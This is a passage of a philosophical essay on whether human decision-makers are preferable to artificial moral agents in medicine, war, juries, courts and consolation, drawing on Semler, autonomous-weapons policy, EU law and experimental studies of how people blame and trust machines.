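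Fabiana can still complain that Camilla used the system. Semler thinks this complaint misidentifies the wrong, since Fabiana objects to losing her job, not just to how Camilla delegated the choice. Semler's objection isn't entirely convincing, because a man who sets a trap on a footpath injures whoever steps in it, although the trap itself does nothing wrong. Camilla likewise dismissed Fabiana by using the system. But Camilla never judged that Fabiana was the one who should go, so Fabiana is right that no moral agent made that judgment about her.

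Semler also worries that people who handed over all their moral decisions to reliable systems that weren't moral agents would have few moral actions left, apart from setting up the systems. But Semler accepts delegation when little is at stake, as with an automated calendar, and when the person affected waives her claim to a decision by a moral agent.

None of this applies to the artificial doctor in the original comparison, because it is a moral agent and can wrong its patients. In practice, though, the reasons for preferring a human are easy to confuse. *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026) discusses software that influenced judges' bail decisions. A critic might say that the software predicts reoffending badly, that it isn't a moral agent, or that it can't recognise the defendant as a person. Better predictions would address only the first complaint. A genuine moral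 agent might also address the second, but people could still dispute whether recognising someone has to involve feeling.

In that interview, recorded in November 2025, Semler said that no existing AI system was even close to being a moral agent, and that people should keep moral decisions for themselves for now. Part of Semler's evidence was that language models were bad at reasoning. For instance, they failed at long multiplication and abandoned correct answers when users objected. That evidence is out of date, because models have become far better at reasoning since those experiments. Semler also doubted whether models have beliefs and intentions at all, and better reasoning might not settle that question.

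### A reason is not a right

Semler writes at one point of grounds for *requiring* humans to make certain decisions, a stronger claim than that we have a reason to prefer them. Someone can have a reason to prefer a human doctor and still sensibly choose the artificial one because it is available at three in the morning. To justify a rule that only humans may make a certain kind of decision, the reason would have to outweigh the machine's advantages in nearly every case. The argument from responsibility doesn't show this by itself, because it leaves open how much the feeling is worth.

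A *right* to a human decision would be stronger still. Somebody would owe the patient a human doctor, and would wrong her by providing an artificial one, even if it treated her equally well. Semler doesn't argue for such a right. In 2020, the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered several possible justifications for one and concluded that none worked in general. He thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually address people's concerns about fairness and privacy better.

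Huq and Semler can both be correct, because patients have good reasons to want many things that they have no right to, such as a doctor with a sense of humour. A right to have the doctor feel guilt would be especially awkward, because nobody can feel guilty on demand. A right to a human decision could guarantee the patient a human doctor without guaranteeing that the doctor would feel sorry.

### Autonomous weapons

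The public debate closest to Commander is about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some critics argue that the decision to kill should weigh on someone. Many other objections have nothing to do with feeling, such as that the weapons might mistake civilians for soldiers or leave nobody to answer for a war crime.

Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, makes this argument in *The machines must not choose who dies*, published on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. He sets aside questions of accuracy and says that killing requires a conscience, which he describes as "the sober, unflinching awareness of what it costs to end a life". A person may authorise the use of an autonomous weapon, but nobody is conscious of the particular death and chooses it when it happens.

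The same is true of a landmine, which may kill someone years after the soldier who laid it has gone home. This needn't trouble Owuamanam, since many people think landmines are wrong as well. Artillery is a harder case for him. A gun crew that fires at a set of coordinates may never find out whom it killed, and may feel very little. But its members at least know they are trying to kill people, and one of them could refuse.

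Compassion is a less suitable reason for preferring a human. A soldier may lower his rifle when he sees that the enemy in front of him is a frightened boy. If his compassion leads to a better decision, that is a reason to think humans decide better, but the comparison here is with an artificial agent that decides equally well. Such an agent would also spare the boy if that was the right thing to do. And other feelings, such as fear and hatred, lead some soldiers to kill people they should have spared.

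The target of a weapon also differs from Eleanor in having no relationship with the person who decides. She might take some comfort in knowing that her commander would grieve for her, but an enemy soldier is unlikely to be comforted by knowing that his killer will feel bad. The value of the feeling, if any, must come from something else. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* appeals to human dignity. It accepts that machines may be able to value and respect human life, but holds that they can't value it as a conscious being can, and it interprets the objection from dignity as an objection to non-conscious agents harming conscious ones. But consciousness can't be enough, because a soldier who kills out of contempt is conscious and hardly respects his victim's dignity. The objection must depend on some appropriate feeling, which consciousness only makes possible.

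The Catholic Church uses several of these arguments together. Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference* describes a position paper of 19 November 2026 in which the Holy See said that machines can only calculate, whereas moral judgment involves conscience and recognising others as people. This denies that a machine could be a moral agent, so it is closer to Semler's argument about Camilla than to the one about Eleanor. According to Vatican News' *Santa Sede*, the paper also says that a weapon's compliance with the laws of war doesn't settle whether people may delegate killing to it, which would apply even to a machine that behaved perfectly.

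Another argument is that delegating lethal decisions insulates politicians and commanders from the moral weight of what they do. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that Pope Francis and Pope Leo XIV have both argued this. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026) reports that the Holy See's representative in Geneva warned in February that when weapons become the combatants, the burden of responsibility disappears and wars become easier to start. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* similarly holds that delegation diminishes the moral agency of those who use the weapons and the dignity of the people attacked.

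This is probably the best practical argument of the group. It requires only that the feeling makes leaders more reluctant to go to war, not that the feeling is valuable in itself. It also holds even if the machine makes battlefield decisions as well as a human, because the decision to start the war is separate. An artificial commander might be as careful with Eleanor's life as any human, but a president who never had to think about commanders' sleepless nights might send her unit to war more readily.

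Governments haven't agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, ended talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding deal that year. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* says that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal.

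A group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. It pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations.

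Requiring human control wouldn't ensure that anybody felt the weight of a killing. An operator with a few seconds to approve each target may feel only tired. The Holy See's paper says that nominal supervision isn't real control, and that military systems must give people a genuine opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. Anyone who wants the decision to weigh on a human being has reason to support this requirement, because people need time to think about whom they are about to kill before they can feel much about it.

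## Who has the standing to judge: jurors and judges

Jurors and judges decide whether somebody else deserves condemnation, whereas doctors and commanders mostly receive blame and thanks from other people. An artificial juror might lack the standing to condemn anyone, even if it always reached the right verdict.

### Standing to blame

Suppose a man who regularly drives home drunk tells his neighbour that she should be ashamed of doing so last night. He is right, but she can fairly answer, "Who are you to blame me?" Philosophers say that he lacks the *standing* to blame her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "standing" in a minimal sense, to mean eligibility to blame someone. People can also lack standing because the matter is none of their business or because they were involved in the wrong, like an officer who condemns a soldier for obeying the officer's own order.

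Philosophers explain what disqualifies the hypocrite in several ways. R. Jay Wallace argues that everyone has an interest in avoiding blame, and that the drunk driver protects his own interest while ignoring his neighbour's, as if he counted for more than she does. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller think that the right to blame rests on people's equality, so someone who rejects that equality forfeits the right. Patrick Todd thinks the man lacks standing because he isn't really committed to the rule against drunk driving. Other philosophers doubt that hypocrites lose their standing, since people also use "Who are you to blame me?" to dodge criticism they deserve.

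None of these explanations obviously rules out an artificial judge. It doesn't drive drunk, and it could be fully committed to the rule. If blame can't hurt it, it may have no interest in avoiding blame, so it couldn't put that interest ahead of anyone else's.

Madva thinks that being immune to blame itself disqualifies a being from blaming others. Madva grants that a zombie's verdicts about who deserves blame would be exactly as reliable as ours, but finds it repugnant to suppose that zombies could "dish it" if they can't "take it".

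It can be taken in more than one way, though. A headteacher might never be upset by criticism, yet listen when parents complain about her, admit her mistakes and correct them. Few people would say that she has no business telling off a pupil, but more might if she refused to hear complaints about herself. An artificial judge could be like her if people could challenge its conduct and it had to answer them. Madva could reply that the headteacher still has plenty to lose, such as her job or a friend, while a zombie has nothing at stake. That is a better objection, but it no longer depends on whether blame hurts.

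### Role-reversible judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) looked for a defence of human judges that would hold even if machines decided better. They expected the common defence, that humans catch mistakes a machine would miss, to weaken as machines improve. They propose that in a democracy the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions. A juror could one day be a defendant, and a juror who knows this will look at the dock and think "there but for the grace of God". A conviction is then something that citizens do to one another as equals, as part of governing themselves.

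They think this explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim that juries arose because of it. They also say that courts will be ready for robot jurors when there are robot defendants.

That condition would be fairly easy to meet if it were only about law. A parliament could make artificial agents liable to prosecution and let courts fine them or switch them off. An artificial juror would then be subject to the same law as the defendant, whether or not it felt anything. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want decision-makers to be open to the *impact* of a decision, and ten years' confinement might have no impact on an agent that didn't mind it. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, a reviewer of their article writes that a robot can't experience punishment as a human being does.

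Human beings, too, can be subject to the law without having much to lose under it, or the reverse. A foreign ambassador would suffer in prison as much as anyone, but diplomatic immunity normally prevents the host country from prosecuting him. A billionaire is liable to parking fines like everyone else but hardly notices them. Neither would be a good choice to set those penalties for other people. Role-reversibility therefore seems to require both conditions, and only having something to lose might depend on feeling. Even without feelings, an artificial agent with plans of its own would lose something if a court switched it off. But prison mostly deprives people of things like evenings with their children, and it is hard to explain why those matter without mentioning what they are like.

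Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democracies need role-reversibility while their judges are human, but argues that it is a formal ideal serving other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. One such end might be to stop officials from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. Human officials need this check because they are tempted to exempt themselves and their friends. An artificial judge with no interests of its own wouldn't have that temptation, although its builders might.

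This reply works only if role-reversibility is a means to something else. Some defendants may care about it for its own sake, as people care about having a vote even when it changes nothing. They may want to be able to say that the people who convicted them live under the same threat.

In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes room for mercy, which a humane legal system needs and which nobody can automate, even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UConn School of Law's summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February, makes the weaker claim that mercy is "far harder to automate" than justice. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved by definition, and legal rules can't fully explain it.

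A machine that only followed rules would have trouble showing mercy, but so would one that ignored them. If a court took a year off every tenth sentence at random, nobody would call the reductions merciful, even though they would be undeserved and no rule about the offenders would explain them. Mercy has to respond to something about the offender, such as his mother dying. Semler's artificial agent could notice that, count it in his favour and send him home to see her. Whether this is mercy or only leniency depends on whether mercy requires someone to feel compassion.

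### Semler's juror

Semler thinks we should always prefer a human juror to an artificial one, even though an artificial juror wouldn't take a dislike to the defendant or be carried away by pity for the victim. This is a firmer conclusion than Semler reaches about doctors. A jury is supposed to consist of the defendant's peers, and Semler denies that an artificial juror could face the defendant as an equal member of the moral community, because although it would be a moral agent, it would have no feelings and couldn't be wronged. Semler also argues that convicting or acquitting someone partly means blaming them or refusing to blame them, which an unfeeling juror can't fully do. Finally, Semler borrows the argument from role-reversibility, which objects that the artificial juror isn't subject to the judgments it hands down.

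The point about peers is weaker than it sounds. Courts look for jurors from the defendant's community, and a woman who, like the guiltless surgeon, couldn't feel guilt could still be a good juror. But others can wrong her, so Semler can still distinguish her from a machine.

How much blaming a juror does depends on the trial. If the only dispute is whether the defendant was the man in the security footage, the jury only has to settle a fact, and it is hard to see what feeling would add. In other trials, jurors speak for the community about how people ought to behave, as when they decide whether a frightened man used reasonable force or whether a driver's carelessness was bad enough to be criminal. Even then, Miranda Fricker's dispassionate juror seems able to condemn a crime without getting angry about it. Semler's argument depends on the further claim that such a juror must be *capable*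 of anger or guilt, which is as disputed for jurors as for everyone else who blames.

The philosopher Silvia Milano raised an objection to Semler that starts from the jury. Christian List and Philip Pettit treat juries as a standard example of a group agent, which can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three people are hearing a claim for breach of contract. The claimant wins only if there was a contract, the other side broke it, and the breach caused a loss. Each of the three rejects a different point and accepts the other two, so they all think the claim should fail. But if they vote on each point separately, every point passes by two votes to one, and the claim succeeds.

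A jury reaches a verdict as a group, but the group itself feels nothing. Societies therefore already seem to let unconscious agents do what Semler would reserve for conscious ones.

Semler answers that the requirement applies to the jury's members. We might reasonably expect each juror to feel bad about their part in a verdict that turns out to be clearly mistaken, though nobody expects the jury as a group to feel terrible about it. A jury of artificial agents would have no conscious members.

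That answers the objection, but it raises a question about mixed juries. A jury with one artificial juror would still have eleven conscious members. Semler can reply that under a rule of unanimity each juror can block a conviction, so each of them decides the defendant's fate. This is a good reason to care who fills each seat, but it is weaker where ten votes out of twelve are enough, or where the artificial juror only advises, for instance by reminding the others what a witness said.

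### The judge who will never be in the dock

Professional judges are a problem for role-reversibility. A well-paid judge will almost certainly never stand trial for burglary. In English law, only a mother can commit infanticide, so a male judge trying such a case could never be in the defendant's position.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the judge and defendant could, in some meaningful sense, swap roles. If it is enough that the judge could in principle be prosecuted for something, a human judge qualifies, but so would an artificial one as soon as the law allowed its prosecution. If prosecution must be a realistic prospect, a great many human judges fail to qualify. A more plausible requirement is that the judge has the same kinds of things to lose as the defendant. A human judge could go to prison for some other crime, and he knows what it would be to lose years with his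 family. But then his standing depends mostly on the vulnerability he shares with the defendant, and little on being subject to the same statute.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), starts from that vulnerability and argues that someone who receives a life sentence deserves a judge who appreciates what is at stake for that particular person, even if an AI system would have passed the same sentence. Susienka calls this appreciation *bearing the moral weight* of the decision, and thinks defendants are owed it as part of *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. Judges and doctors especially owe it, because their roles give them duties to the person in front of them.

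Part of Susienka's argument concerns today's AI systems, which judge a defendant by statistics about people who resemble him in a few respects and, in Susienka's view, can't take up a responsibility as their own. Neither complaint would apply to an artificial judge that was a genuine moral agent and studied the individual case. Susienka's remaining reasons are that such a judge would still lack emotions, human vulnerability and the obligations that human beings have to one another. These reasons don't rule out the judge from the suburbs, who will never be a burglar but can be ill, ashamed or bereaved.

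Susienka also argues that handing sentencing over to AI would be bad for the people who used to do it. A judge who has to announce a harsh sentence to the person who will serve it may be prompted to wonder whether the law should be so harsh. If judges and citizens stopped making such decisions, they might stop questioning the law. This argument is useful because it doesn't depend on whether the judge's feelings have any value to the defendant. Those feelings could matter just because they lead someone to press for a better law.

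Semler stops short of defending a right to a human decision, but Susienka defends one for at least some high-stakes cases and would let public debate settle which ones. However, Susienka doesn't rule out allowing an AI judge for a defendant who prefers one because the courts have long treated their group unfairly.

Such a defendant might cite Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022), which argues that automated decisions can make people freer and more equal. It holds that people are unfree when they depend on an official's discretion and unequal when that official ranks above them, and that a system that applies the rules without discretion removes both problems. But this argument supports a machine that exercises no judgment. An artificial judge of Semler's kind would weigh each case for itself, so defendants would depend on its discretion as much as they do on a human judge's.

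### The arbitrator both sides chose

An arbitrator is a private judge whom both sides agree to obey. Suppose a builder and a supplier disagree about who should pay for a late delivery of steel, and they choose a retired engineer to decide. She will never buy steel again, so she couldn't plausibly end up in their position, but neither has any reason to mind. Her authority comes from their agreement, so she doesn't need to be a fellow citizen who lives under the same threat. She may not have to blame anyone either, since one side can owe the other money without having behaved badly.

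If the builder and the supplier chose an artificial arbitrator because it was quick and cheap, it is hard to see what the arbitration would lack. Semler concedes that the right choice sometimes depends on what the people affected care about, and this seems to be such a case.

Other arbitrations are less like this. A waitress may have accepted arbitration in the small print of her employment contract, long before her manager harassed her. She didn't really choose the arbitrator, and she wants someone to declare that the manager wronged her, as well as to award her money. The engineer was unobjectionable mostly because the parties had consented and blame wasn't at issue, and neither is true here. The value of a human arbitrator therefore depends more on the dispute than on whether the hearing takes place in a court.

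### What the law requires

European law already limits decisions by machines, for reasons that have little to do with feeling. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A separate directive contains a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

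The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left the change out, so they seem to have had doubts too.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, *Annex III*, includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system searches past decisions for patterns of reasoning and drafts suggestions and passages for the final judgment. The Commission counts it as high-risk because its combined output may materially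 influence the outcome, even if some of its parts would be harmless alone.

*Recital 61* of the EU AI Act explains that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". It cites concerns about bias, error, opacity and the right to a fair trial. The Act's high-risk category also covers arbitration and other private ways of settling disputes if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, so the builder and the supplier couldn't avoid the rules by agreeing on an artificial arbitrator. The category excludes anonymising judgments and other office work that doesn't affect individual cases.

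These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, the European Parliament and Council agreed on a new timetable (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties for uses on the list, including those in courts, now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover start on 2 August 2028.

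Courts have mostly based the case for human judges on accountability. Guidance that the judiciary of England and Wales updated in 2025 holds judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy the same year that forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or judgments, on the ground that responsibility for a judgment lies entirely with the judge. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet*, Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge, gives a different reason: "model drift", in which a system that began in line with human values gradually moves away from them. Better engineering might solve this reliability problem. The English and Indian rules would still apply if it did, but a judge could follow them without feeling anything.

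## How people react to machines that decide, harm or console

Much of the case for a human doctor or commander rests on claims about what people want. The family wants somebody to feel guilty, the dying man wants his nurse to be sorry, and Eleanor wants her death to matter to whoever orders it. Psychologists have tested related claims by describing machines to people and measuring their reactions. Most studies of decisions and blame predate the everyday use of chatbots, but the best studies of consolation are recent.

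### Sal and the wallet

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 179 adults to imagine humanoid machines that look, talk and act like people. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions and consciously deliberate, and others read that they do none of these things. One of the machines, Sal, sees a man leave his wallet behind in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants' average agreement that Sal acted of his own free will was 4.98 when he was described as conscious and 2.97 when he wasn't. Shepherd gives no figures for moral responsibility, praise and blame, but says those answers followed the same pattern.

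The unconscious Sal is about as close to a philosopher's zombie as an experiment can get, and nearly three quarters of those who read about him agreed that such a being made sense. But they had been told that he lacked conscious deliberation as well as feeling. They were also less willing to say that he had *decided* to take the wallet, so some of them may have pictured a machine that doesn't make decisions, which hardly anyone would hold responsible even if it had feelings.

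Nahmias (2019), in *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?*, describes a follow-up that separated some of these abilities. The robots or aliens in its stories either had or lacked conscious sensations, conscious emotions, and language and intelligence. People's judgments about whether these beings had free will depended more on the ability to feel emotions than on the ability to have sensations or even to reason. On this evidence, ordinary opinion is closer to Madva's view of zombies than to Levy's.

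In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. They rated the AI systems low on capacity for experience, low to moderate on capacity to think and plan, and higher than either on moral agency. So people may believe that responsibility requires emotion when they read about Sal, but still treat an actual chatbot as able to do wrong.

### Anger at a hiring algorithm

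*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people get less angry when a machine discriminates. About 800 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because women's applications were rated lower. In one version a human resources specialist rated the applications, and in the other a self-learning algorithm did. Average outrage was 73 out of 100 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

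An initial sample of 240 showed no significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more people. Five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination, including one with 1,503 people in Britain, found the same gap. The gap also appeared among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, where it was widest among those who said they knew most about AI.

Companies don't necessarily escape blame by using an algorithm. In another experiment, before people heard about any discrimination, they were angrier at a company if an algorithm screened its applicants than if a person did. After they heard about the discrimination, they were about equally angry in both cases. But in the last study, people were less likely to find a company legally liable if an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated.

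Companies also get less credit for what their algorithms do well. When a company hired unusually many women, people's approval averaged 51 out of 100 if a human specialist had favoured the women and 42 if an algorithm had. People saw less of a praiseworthy motive in the algorithm, which fits the view that gratitude and praise are responses to goodwill.

These experiments measured anger at what the algorithm did, because the researchers suspected that people might not see an algorithm as a possible target of outrage. A participant could therefore report strong outrage without resenting the software, much as Fricker's protesters object to an act without blaming an agent.

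Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported a contrary result in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement isn't just between rival laboratories. People were probably less angry at algorithms in the cases that Bigman and Wilson's team studied, but that may not hold for every biased algorithm.

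### Blame and punishment

People readily say that they blame machines. *Human perceptions on moral responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used stories about bail decisions and found that people blamed an AI system about as much as a human for the same decision, but gave the human more responsibility for what ought to happen in future.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), the same three researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, examined what makes people blame a machine. In three studies with 1,153 people, participants blamed designers and users more if the outcome seemed unfair or harmful, but this hardly affected how much they blamed the machine. They blamed the machine more if they thought blame was a suitable response to machines at all. Someone who says she blames an artificial doctor may therefore be expressing her opinion that machines can be blameworthy, which isn't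 independent evidence that the opinion is right.

Gabriel Lima and other colleagues found a similar tension over punishment in a study of more than 3,000 people, published in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, a collection edited by Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, although they didn't think these agents had mental states and doubted that punishing them would achieve deterrence or retribution. They seem to have experienced Danaher's retribution gap and recognised the conflict in their own views.

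Several parties usually contribute to an accident. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less. The researchers therefore expect the public to underreact to faults in automated cars. In *Who’s to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham note that earlier research mostly concerned agents acting alone or machines under human supervision. They ran three studies, with 628 people, on harm to which a human and a machine each contribute independently.

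Answers about responsibility are also hard to interpret, because people use the word loosely. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes research on car warning systems in which people considered an AI assistant a tool but still held it partly responsible. They gave active assistants more credit than blame, which is surprising given how little credit the hiring algorithm got. A driver who calls the warning system partly responsible may only mean that the crash wouldn't have happened without it, as she might say of worn brakes.

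In three studies, Joo found that people who attributed a humanlike mind to an AI system blamed it more for moral transgressions. That supports Danaher's worry about robots made to look human. But people can see a mind in a machine without believing that it feels. Other experiments have found that people blame an "autonomous robot" more than a "machine" because they think it has more control over what it does. Those experiments found no sign that beliefs about its feelings make a difference.

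### Who should make the decision

In 2018, Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of whether people accept machines as decision-makers in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Participants in the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or machine to decide.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
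| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant a prisoner parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike on a terrorist (successful and failed strikes combined) | 3.53 | 1.90 |

People objected to the machine even when its decision turned out well, so bad results can't fully explain their aversion. Participants also rated how well each decision-maker could think and how much it could feel, and in most of the studies both ratings helped to explain the aversion. The machine's perceived inability to think mattered much more for parole, while its perceived lack of feeling mattered more for the missile strike. For the successful surgery, only the rating for thinking made a clear difference. These are correlations, and someone who dislikes the idea of a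 machine judge may rate it lower on everything.

Bigman and Gray also changed how the surgical computer spoke. In one study, 240 people heard it say either in a flat voice that it had no emotions or in an expressive voice that it had them. The expressive voice made no significant difference to whether people thought the computer should decide. However, it barely convinced them that the computer could feel, raising their rating of that ability only from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how people would treat a machine that they were convinced could feel.

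Competence had a larger effect. Another group chose whether a doctor or the computer should decide about the surgery. Only 7% chose the computer when both succeeded 75% of the time, but 72% chose it when it succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%.

This experiment comes closest to Semler's comparison, and it seems to support Semler on both points. Nearly everyone preferred the human when the two were equally successful, but most gave this up for a better chance of a good result. Participants couldn't answer that they didn't mind, so a very slight preference for the doctor would have looked the same as a strong one. The computer was also a "statistics-based" system, whereas Semler's artificial doctor is a moral agent. People who rejected the computer may have wanted a decision-maker that could understand what was at stake, which is closer to Fabiana's complaint about being dismissed by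 software than to a wish for felt guilt.

The computer's advantage also had to be obvious. When other participants each read about only one decision-maker, they found a computer with a 95% success rate no more acceptable than one with a 75% rate, and slightly less acceptable than an average doctor. Patients are usually in this position, since hospitals seldom show them two success rates side by side.

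When 100 people could choose a doctor, a computer, or a doctor advised by a computer, 64 chose the advised doctor, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer. They would presumably also approve of a human commander with an artificial adviser.

Some of the aversion comes from what people expect a machine to decide. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people. Participants expected an artificial adviser to be more willing than a human one to sacrifice one person for the greater good, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. Semler's comparison excludes this worry, but participants in an experiment may find it harder to set aside.

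The preference can also change with the situation. In experiments about forced medication, people accepted humans medicating a patient against his will but didn't accept machines doing so, even when the circumstances and results were identical. They accepted both human and robot nurses who refused an order to do it. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues found that people became more willing to let an algorithm make medical decisions when inequality threatened them. A patient who expects a doctor to be prejudiced against her may prefer a machine partly because it has no feelings.

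### Who wrote the reply

Experiments on consolation are a more direct test of the value of feeling, because researchers can keep the words the same and change only who people think wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants typically described a recent emotional experience and then read a reply. A language model had written every reply, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from another person. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading it. The effect was weaker if they suspected the other person had used AI.

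The difference isn't large. In the first study it was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Zhao (2025) repeated that study for a university class, with 272 participants and a newer model, and found a difference of nearly half a standard deviation (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). Even so, people who knew that a machine had written to them rated its empathy above 8 out of 10 on average.

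The difference seems to arise because people accept that a machine can understand their trouble but doubt that it can share the trouble or care about it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that the researchers had the model write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or care. People rated the replies that emphasised understanding almost the same whoever they thought had written them, but the supposed author affected their ratings of the other two kinds. General prejudice against machines should have lowered the ratings of all three.

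Chatbots usually disclose that they are chatbots, so studies with accurate labels are also relevant. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked people to imagine a painful event, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died, and then choose whether to read a reply from a human or from ChatGPT. In three studies, participants chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. But they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic and thought more effort had gone into them.

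Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies. The third used better human replies, some by trained crisis responders, and ChatGPT's lead shrank from about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale to about 0.2. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports earlier experiments with 556 people, in which outsiders preferred AI replies even to those of crisis responders, and even when they knew which replies came from AI. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites a review that pooled data from 13 studies and also found that AI was perceived as more empathetic. The paper adds that most of the comparisons used written text, and that the raters were often not the people who needed comfort.

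These results are consistent with Rubin's if people judge the words and the author separately. ChatGPT often writes a better letter of condolence than a student, but many people would still rather hear from the student.

Rubin's team offered people an immediate reply from AI or a later one from a human. According to the magazine Nautilus, 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human. Some even chose to wait so that a person would read what they had written, without getting any reply. Better wording can't explain that choice. It is therefore the strongest evidence here that people want something from a human that a perfect imitation wouldn't provide. Saying they would wait required no sacrifice, though, and someone in a crisis might choose differently.

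In Rubin's main result, the people who felt most comforted wrongly believed that another person had read their story and cared about it. They benefited from *believing* that somebody cared, and a hospital could produce the same benefit by lying about who writes its messages. If they would feel cheated on learning the truth, as Ernie did about Bert, then they wanted somebody actually to care, which a rating taken before they find out can't measure.

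### From reactions to reasons

People sometimes blame a person even when they don't think he acted freely. In another of Shepherd's experiments, 144 people read about Jim, who has no conscious control over his left hand because of a neurological defect. Jim loses money to another man at darts, and the hand punches the man in the nose. Some participants had read that Jim loves fighting and has "KILL" tattooed on his fist, and others that he is a pacifist. Neither group thought he had acted freely, but those who read about the violent Jim tended to say that he deserved blame, while the others didn't. Shepherd suspects that the first group wanted to blame him. People who dislike a company, or AI in general, may want to blame the company's software in the same way.

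The philosopher Markus Kneer separates the question of who can justly be held responsible for a robot's harm from that of whom people actually blame. Shepherd doesn't think popular opinion settles philosophical theories either, but says philosophers who depart from it should be able to justify doing so. That seems fair. If most people think responsibility requires emotion, Levy and Semler should explain why it doesn't, and both have tried. We can't judge from the surveys whether their explanations succeed.

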